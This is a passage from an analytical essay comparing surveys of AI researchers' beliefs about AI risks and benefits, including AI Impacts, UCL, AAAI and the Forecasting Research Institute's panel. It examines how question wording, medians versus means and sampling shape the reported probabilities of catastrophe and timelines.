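For a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, carried out in late 2025, experts on AI risk chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (both 21.6). As in the UCL survey, no worry had a majority, and deliberate harm by people came first. Concern about power was much more common here, perhaps because these experts work on risk, or because they could name their second and third worries as well as their first.

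The same experts thought AI could cause catastrophes in the near future, so their answers don't fit a division between mild present harms and extreme future ones. Their average estimate for 18 of the 24 risks was at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy, a threshold much lower than extinction. For AI misalignment, the experts' average was about 17 percent without new precautions and 9 percent with them.

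### The AAAI survey

The other main source for the "normal" reading is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It accompanied a report that 24 experienced researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025 under the society's president, Francesca Rossi (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The survey received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

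TechSpot reports that 76 percent of respondents thought the largest companies' strategy of scaling up current approaches with more computing power and data was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Asked to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, 77 percent chose the latter.

The 77 percent fits the picture of a cautious profession, but it's easy to read too much into it, because almost anybody can endorse an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, including someone who thinks the present balance is acceptable. And 70 percent opposed halting research on AGI, so most of the 77 percent did not want it to stop.

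Respondents also chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Just over 55 percent answered on reasoning and 31 percent on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world. AAAI warns in its chapter on embodied AI that this self-selection introduces a bias. In the part on ethics and safety, 75 percent counted misinformation among the most pressing challenges and 58.75 percent counted privacy. Nearly all the percentages in that part are exact multiples of 1/160, so they apparently describe about 160 people, a third of the sample. Still, the figure for misinformation is very close to the 77 percent in the UCL survey, which had a different list and a much larger sample.

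The chapter on ethics and safety suggests another reason why so few researchers bring up extinction. Its chairs, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, write that the field went through several "winters", when funding and respect fell sharply after researchers had promised too much. Many machine learning researchers avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence". The community learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom took over the subject. If that is right, the 3 percent partly reflects which worries researchers consider respectable.

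Conitzer and Russell also reject the idea that ethics researchers care about present harms and safety researchers about future ones. They argue that a self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is a present safety problem, and that it would be unethical now to build a machine with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. Of the respondents on this theme, 56 percent thought that people working on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate better.

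### What has changed since 2024

Researchers answered the UCL survey before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, and AI has advanced a great deal since. METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. That was about an hour in March 2025, when AAAI published its report. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts written by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems.

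Some of the opinions in the AAAI survey look dated. Of those who answered the question on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic methods, in which people program explicit rules and logic. Companies have since made a lot of progress with language models that learn from data.

The view of the 76 percent on scaling is harder to judge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had been the main driver of recent growth in capabilities. A skeptic of scaling could take this as support, since adding computing power and data was not enough, while a believer could answer that reasoning models extend the approaches of 2024. The survey question did not define "current AI approaches", so both can claim that events support them.

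These advances could have moved researchers' worries in either direction, so the 3 percent may no longer hold. Someone who named hype in 2024 might choose differently now, but a model that can find flaws in software also gives people who feared malicious use more reason to worry.

### Whether the people closest to AI are less certain

O'Donovan and colleagues explain the contrast between researchers and the public debate with a phrase from the sociology of science, "distance lends enchantment". They argue that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain, and that confident predictions of paradise or doom come from people further from it. According to Tech Brew, they meant the leaders of AI companies, evangelists and self-proclaimed experts.

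The sociologist Harry Collins explains the phrase in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. The further people are from scientific work, the more settled its results look to them. Scientists who repeat an experiment and get a different result can't conclude that the original was wrong unless they know they repeated it properly. Much of the skill is tacit, so they can argue indefinitely about whether they did. Outsiders see only the published result and miss the argument.

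Another sociologist, MacKenzie (1998), found in *The Certainty Trough* that confidence in a technology is highest among people at a middle distance from it, who are committed to it but don't make it themselves. An investor or a sales director at an AI company would fit this description well. In his account, the people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain because they know its weak points, and so are outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise.

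Being close to a technology does not always make people better judges of it. Lahsen spent time with climate modelers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that the modelers were sometimes less able than users to see the flaws in their own models. She also found it hard to tell producers from users, which is a difficulty in AI too. A professor can contribute to knowledge about AI by publishing a paper on a commercial language model while knowing nothing about how the company trained it.

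The UCL results only partly support the argument. They show that researchers disagree with one another, but people who disagree can each be certain of their views. On the questions about training data and about risks and benefits, researchers took a definite view more often than the public did. The team also didn't survey company leaders or evangelists, so it couldn't compare their certainty with the researchers'. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry (7 percent versus 4 percent), which does support the argument. But they were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks.

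Most of the respondents were academics, so they were also at some distance from the most capable models. Karanam calls them "most influential in steering" AI's development, while O'Donovan and colleagues allow that private capital and national security may matter more. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, people at frontier companies sounded surer than academics about where AI was heading. Going by Collins's phrase, the academics should have sounded surer, unless the company researchers belong to MacKenzie's confident middle.

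## The case that most researchers are hopeful and worried at once

A researcher who worries most about misinformation may also expect AI to help cure diseases and think there is a small chance that it kills everyone. Asking only for her greatest worry would miss the other two opinions. Several research teams have instead asked about good and bad outcomes separately, and found that many researchers expect a good deal of both.

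### Probabilities for the best and worst outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had published AI papers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The largest round, in October 2023, drew answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of five leading conferences or in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results three months later. The journal version (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) appeared under the same title in October 2025, two years after the survey.

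The central question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point, then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 percent of these net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, but the mean was 9 percent because a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or more.

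AI Impacts concluded that few researchers are confident optimists or pessimists, but this is truer of the pessimists. If 48 percent of the net optimists gave disaster a 5 percent chance or more, the other 52 percent, about 35 percent of the whole sample, gave it less. By the same arithmetic, at most 13 percent of the sample were pessimists who gave extremely good outcomes less than a 5 percent chance.

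Grace and colleagues also report that 64 percent gave some probability to both extremes, but someone who gave 1 percent to each would count. No more than 58 percent can have given 5 percent or more to both, because only 58 percent gave that much to the bad extreme.

Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Critics object to asking for such probabilities at all.

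The same researchers also took more familiar harms seriously. About half of them, chosen at random, rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Of these, 86 percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 percent said the same of manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73 percent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73 percent for dangerous groups using it to make things like engineered viruses, and 71 percent for worsening inequality. In the full sample, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, about 44 percent of researchers held that view and also worried about false information. This overlap makes it hard to divide researchers into those who worry about misinformation and those who worry about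 extinction.

Most respondents (82 percent) thought it likely that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69 percent thought it likely that some would often surprise people. But of the 11 traits they were asked about, only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below even odds. A researcher who expects unpredictable machines that probably won't seek power doesn't fit well into either outlook that Field found, AI as a controllable tool or AI as an uncontrollable agent.

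This mixture isn't new. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in 2023. The most noticeable change came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean probability fell from 14 to 9 percent. In the same fourteen months, the date by which researchers gave HLMI even odds of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner without thinking it more dangerous, in a year when open letters about AI risk were widely publicized.

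The fall barely showed in answers to the more direct questions about extinction. The mean answer to the most general of these was 15.7 percent in 2022, when only 149 people answered it, and 16.2 percent in 2023. In both years, about a third of respondents wanted society to give safety research "much more" priority, more than twice the share in 2016.

### Benefits and risks on separate scales

Bao and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists. They used latent profile analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers, to study how people perceived AI's risks and benefits. They then compared the scientists with the public.

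In their summary of these results, O'Donovan and colleagues explain that "ambivalent" people perceive high risks and high benefits. Going by the names of three other profiles, "positive" people see high benefits and low risks, "skeptical" people see the reverse, and "indifferent" people see little of either. "Ambiguous" presumably describes people whose answers were middling or showed no clear leaning.

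| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Ambivalence was the most common profile among scientists, but it did not describe a majority of them. About 30 percent of scientists took a side, either positive or skeptical, as did about 30 percent of the public. Most of the scientists who took a side were positive, while most of the public who did so were skeptical.

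If the profile names mean what they seem to, the two groups differ mainly over benefits. The profiles add up to about 50 percent of scientists and 47 percent of the public seeing high risks, but 62 percent of scientists and only 26 percent of the public seeing high benefits. This matches the UCL survey, in which researchers shared many of the public's worries but few of its doubts about the benefits. Tech Brew reports that 75 percent of the researchers in that survey expected AI to improve access to education and 72 percent expected it to make jobs easier. Fewer than 1 percent said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the UK public.

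Latent profile analysis produces groups even when opinions vary smoothly from one person to the next. A somewhat different number of profiles could have made the ambivalent group larger or smaller. A scientist who perceives high risks could also be thinking of biased algorithms or lost jobs rather than extinction. Bao and colleagues' results therefore support the general idea that researchers are both hopeful and worried, but not the specific probabilities in the AI Impacts survey.

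### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on existential risk, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute asks the same people new questions every month and plans to continue through 2028, so it can track how individuals change their minds. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so it can only compare one group with the next.

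The first waves included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The institute chose experts for their standing in their fields, so they aren't a random sample, and many have never built an AI system. Only 20 of the people from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

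These professions made very similar forecasts. When the institute compared the expert groups question by question, 7.8 percent of the differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. This is evidence against the idea that economists are skeptical and company staff excited. It is also hard to reconcile with the interviews in which researchers at frontier companies sounded more confident than academics, though 20 people are too few to show what frontier staff in particular believe.

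An early result from LEAP seemed to show clearly mixed expectations. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but falls well short of transforming society.

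But the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was to be the closest match. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, would answer 25 percent for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance of being the best match. After readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, the institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

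The correction matters for the claim that researchers are ambivalent, because a forecast of how a group will split can look just like one person's uncertainty. The AI Impacts survey avoids this problem because its respondents gave their own probabilities, and Grace and colleagues counted how many individuals assigned some probability to both extremes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Among experts who had answered the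 same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

Silver's scale measures the size of an impact, not whether people will welcome it. On the panel, 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI's overall impact in the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Most experts also thought AI would make people better at solving problems (72.7 percent) and making difficult decisions (58.3 percent), but 68.4 percent expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. At least a quarter of the experts must therefore have expected both a positive overall impact and harm to people's ability to form relationships.

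Later waves showed both the worry and the hope more clearly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Those thresholds are far below extinction, since a single plane crash can kill 50 people. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, on benefits, in which the same panel thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

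The median expert in Wave 8 gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects it to do so in 2050. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the date with even odds is roughly between 2050 and 2065. These experts, surveyed in 2026, were more cautious than the paper authors surveyed in 2023, who gave even odds that machines able to do physical work as well would exist by 2047.

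### How good the forecasts have been

These surveys show what people believe, and researchers' beliefs about AI have often been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

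Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carried a million-dollar award. According to Todd, the median answer in the December 2024 round was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

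LEAP's experts made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. In Wave 8 the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR had already recorded 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before that survey closed.

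Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, AI 2027, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. The experts were much worse at predicting what AI would be able to do than how soon it would change the economy.

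This record is a good reason to distrust dates such as 2047 and 2050, but it has less bearing on the median author's 5 percent chance of disaster. If AI is dangerous partly because society needs time to prepare, faster progress makes disaster more likely than the authors thought in 2023. But faster progress would also bring forward the medical and economic benefits many of them expected, and might give researchers better tools for making AI safe.

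AI Impacts makes a more modest argument for listening to researchers. Even if they are poor forecasters, a survey of them can disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, but they think the researchers' guesses belong alongside other evidence.

### A considered view or a way of not choosing

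Someone who gives both extremes a few percent may have weighed the arguments, or may just be unwilling to rule anything out. The clearest sign of the latter is in AI Impacts' survey, which asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" (the example for the latter was "I can't remember thinking about this") gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this to argue that the result was not produced by worried people answering in large numbers. But it also means that many researchers gave this figure without having thought much about the subject, and they may have meant little more than "unlikely but possible."

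Answers to other questions also suggest that some researchers had not considered how their opinions fit together. More than half of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet more than half of the full sample gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so some must have held both views. Similarly, 54 percent called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

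A researcher can consistently think that most public fears of AI come from films and still have a different, better-founded fear herself. She can also think alignment is important but too difficult to make progress on yet, or better left to others.

There are reasons to think the mixed answers reflect real opinions. A respondent with no opinion could have divided the 100 percent evenly among the five kinds of outcome, giving extinction-level disaster 20 percent, but most gave it much less. Familiarity with the subject also doesn't seem to make people confident optimists. Grace and colleagues found that those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities of disaster, though this may be because worried people spend more time thinking about it.

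Giving weight to both extremes is also a reasonable response to a very powerful technology. A machine that could design new medicines could also help someone design a virus, so anyone who becomes more confident in its abilities has reason to expect both more good and more harm. In Bao and colleagues' survey, the ambivalent scientists were the ones who thought AI would have large effects, both good and bad.

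A researcher who is both hopeful and worried can still belong to one of the camps. Among the 59 safety leaders who gave estimates in February 2026, the lowest was 5 percent, the same as the median paper author's. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of a wonderful future could want companies to race ahead for the benefits, or to stop until they can reduce the danger. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote of both a "dramatically better future" and losing control of AI, and asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing development.

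## How the wording of a question changes the answer

About 3 percent of the researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Quoting only one of these results can make researchers look either calm or alarmed about extinction. Both can be true of the same people, because the UCL question measures which risk worries them most and the AI Impacts question measures how likely they think such an outcome is.

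### A thousand imaginary researchers

Suppose 450 of 1,000 researchers think AI has at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction or something as bad. When all 1,000 are asked what one thing worries them most about AI, 34 name existential risk, the same share as in the UCL survey. At least 416 of the 450 must then have named something else, but they haven't contradicted themselves. One of them might think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending civilization in the next few centuries and is certain to flood the next election with faked videos. She would count among the 450 and still name the videos as her greatest worry.

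If only 380 of the 1,000 see a 10 percent chance of disaster, at least 346 of them must name another worry. If 510 do, at least 476 must. The two surveys are therefore consistent only if at least nine in ten of the researchers who see that chance worry more about something else. Counting answers about alignment and control as well could raise the 34 to 74, which would lower this share to about four in five.

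The thousand are imaginary because AI Impacts surveyed one group of people in October 2023 and UCL surveyed a different group in the summer of 2024. Opinion may also have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

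There is some evidence from within a single survey, though. Grace and colleagues ranked their 11 scenarios by how many respondents chose "extreme concern." The same sample that gave the alarming probabilities put a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals seventh, behind false information, inequality and biased systems.

This removes the contradiction, but the answers are still puzzling, because a 10 percent chance of losing eight billion people equals 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi writes that anyone who believed in a 10 percent chance of extinction should feel extreme concern about it, as he does. He suggests that respondents pictured machines that outperform people at everything when they gave probabilities, but pictured the AI of 2023 when they rated their concerns.

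People may also worry most about risks that are near or that they could help prevent. Or they may not believe the 10 percent figure in a way that affects anything else they think. Ratings of concern can't show which explanation is right. As Grace and colleagues point out, a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

### Why the median and the mean tell different stories

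In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The headlines could have reported 16 percent from the same survey answers.

Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 66 percent. The median, the answer in the middle, is 5 percent. The mean is 144 divided by 9, or 16 percent. The two highest answers make up 106 of the 144 points, so the mean depends mostly on them. If the highest answer were 21 instead of 66, the mean would fall to 11 percent and the median would stay at 5. Four of the nine, or 44 percent, gave at least a 10 percent chance, so "nearly half see at least a one in ten chance" would also be an accurate headline.

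These invented answers closely resemble the real answers to AI Impacts' most general question about extinction, shown in the second row of this table. Every respondent also answered the question in the top row, and each of the other two versions went to about a quarter of the sample.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 9% | 5% | 38% |
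| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The median in the third row is 10 percent, double the 5 percent above it, mostly because people answer in round numbers. Almost nobody answers 7 percent, as thezvi points out, so the median stays at 5 until half the respondents say 10 or more, and then jumps. If the middle one of the nine imaginary researchers said 10 instead of 5, the median would double, but the mean would rise only from 16 to 16.6. Thezvi recommends reporting the whole range, with medians of 5 to 10 percent and means of 9 to 19 percent.

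The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean makes sense for pooling the group's estimates with equal weight, but a few extreme answers can badly distort it, especially when the question is about dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers to a question about how many years it will take until there is a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. The median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. AI Impacts had recorded "never" as 100 million years, so fewer than one such answer in a hundred could produce that mean. To avoid this problem, AI Impacts bases its published forecasts on the average of respondents' probabilities for each year, not the average of their dates.

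### Tasks against occupations, and dates against probabilities

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject. AI Impacts looked for these effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of its questions.

One group of respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that machines could beat people at every task. Another estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts combined the answers and found a 50% chance that machines would reach the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116. This gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that could outperform a surgeon at every part of the job could presumably replace the surgeon, so the two dates should be about the same. The gap was also more than sixty years in the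 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The two versions differed in more than one word, so it is hard to say what caused the gap. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Considering hard cases first could have made them more cautious. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when society would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility.

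The other experiment is a cleaner test of wording because both versions of the question were about the same event. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away.

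Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show how the two effects combine:

| What machines could do | Median years until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

In 2023, researchers put the chance that machines would surpass people at everything by 2043 at 50 percent, 30 percent or 2 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Asking for a date instead of a probability also changed their answers about less exotic machines. When respondents estimated the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median was 50 percent. Among those asked instead for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, about 85 percent named 2043 or earlier.

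People with settled expectations would give roughly the same forecast whichever wording they saw. Many respondents probably had no date in mind before the survey and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable." But nobody saw both versions, so the experiments don't show that any individual contradicted himself. Some respondents clearly had firm views. When Adamczewski looked at the probabilities that respondents' answers implied for every occupation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent, so an average would describe hardly anyone.

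Changes in the forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost the same. In 2022, the combined answers to the two versions of the question gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years. A year later, even the answers to the version that produces later dates gave 34 years. The shift toward earlier dates was therefore real, even if one doubts the 2047 date.

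Readers are rarely told the date for occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He recommends merging the answers to the two questions and reporting a range, in which the median expert sees a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This range is less misleading than a single year, though merging incompatible answers doesn't make them any better thought out.

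### The dispute over the extinction questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully.

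His objection to the assumption is correct for one of the four versions, the question about the long-run effect of HLMI. The other three ask about future AI in general and don't assume that HLMI will arrive. The version with the assumption also had the lowest mean, so the assumption can't explain why the numbers are high. A more likely reason for that low mean is that respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, so any points they gave to disaster had to be taken from the other outcomes.

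Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, what the AI could do, or when. One version of the question does name a broad mechanism, human inability to control AI, and it drew the highest estimates. It shouldn't have, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together.

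Chance would not readily produce a difference between means of 16.2 and 19.4 percent in samples of this size, and the 2022 survey had a similar difference (15.7 and 20.5 percent). thezvi wonders whether this is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one that includes it. He also suggests that mentioning loss of control may have made people think for the first time about what might happen. Either explanation supports van Erven's broader point, because it means respondents had not thought through how a disaster could happen before they gave a number.

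Van Erven also called such questions a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. This is an objection to how people use the results rather than to the results themselves.

The UCL team objects to asking for forecasts at all. O'Donovan and colleagues write that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals very little of researchers' diversity or uncertainty. They are right to doubt the forecasts, given the experiments with dates and researchers' poor record of predicting AI progress. Their point about diversity and uncertainty is less convincing. Answers to the general extinction question had a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which shows wide disagreement, and people can express uncertainty by giving a probability in a way they can't by naming one worry. The UCL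 team's own question about whether AGI is inevitable also asks for a kind of forecast.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers consider existential risk a real concern, though not to the exclusion of other subjects. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she says that nobody can avoid guessing, since a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about its harms and benefits. She would rather hear the guesses of many informed people than rely on the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

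Her main defense of the numbers is that four versions of the question produced similar medians, 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the fourth. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one phrase. But the medians agree partly because people answered in round numbers, so small shifts in opinion hardly change the median. The means for the same four versions differ by a factor of two.

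All four versions also had respondents answer in percentages, and changing the format can change the answers a great deal. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, one group of college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X." Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers responded similarly, an estimate of 5 percent could become roughly one in ten million.

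Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if they had also meant something tiny. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. She also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI, and had presumably come across other small probabilities in doing so, gave a median of 9 percent. These arguments are reasonable, and AI researchers handle numbers better than most people, but AI Impacts could test for the effect directly by giving some of its respondents the other format.

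Grace concedes that it isn't clear what sort of disaster respondents had in mind. The direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," and some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments. She thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. The headlines about wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the respondents had said.

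The objections cast serious doubt on the exact figures, but much less on the claim that a large share of researchers in 2023 would not rule out a disaster on this scale. To refute that claim, a critic would have to show that most of the people who answered 5 or 10 percent meant something close to zero.

### What a better survey would ask

The most useful change would be to ask the same people both the open question and the probability question. Each researcher would first write down what most worries her about AI, before any list or definition could influence her, and then estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe. Surveyors could then count, rather than guess, how many of those who say 10 percent also name extinction as their main worry. They could also ask the others why they named something else.

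Surveys should define the catastrophe, set a deadline for it, and ask separately about extinction and a permanent loss of human control. When AI Impacts added a 100-year limit to one version of its question, the mean was about two points lower than without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Perhaps respondents already had the coming century in mind. A shorter period, such as the years to 2050, would be more useful to a government, and some of the forecasts could be checked within respondents' lifetimes.

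Respondents should also be able to say that they have no opinion. They could skip most of the AI Impacts questions, but they had to answer the one about the long-run effects of HLMI to continue. Some people who could make a sensible guess would choose that option instead, so a survey could let people decline, then ask those who did for their best guess and report the two groups separately. If the median of 5 percent came mainly from people who had first said they had no opinion, it would deserve much less weight than it has received.

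## Who answers the surveys, and who is missing

Even a well-worded question can mislead if the people who answer it think differently from those who don't. Most of the researchers invited to the AI Impacts and UCL surveys did not take part, and some of the people who know most about frontier models were never on the mailing lists.

### Two mailing lists

A sampling frame is the list from which surveyors choose whom to invite. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published at six venues in 2022. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Grace and colleagues report that 1,607 of these addresses failed and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent among the working addresses.

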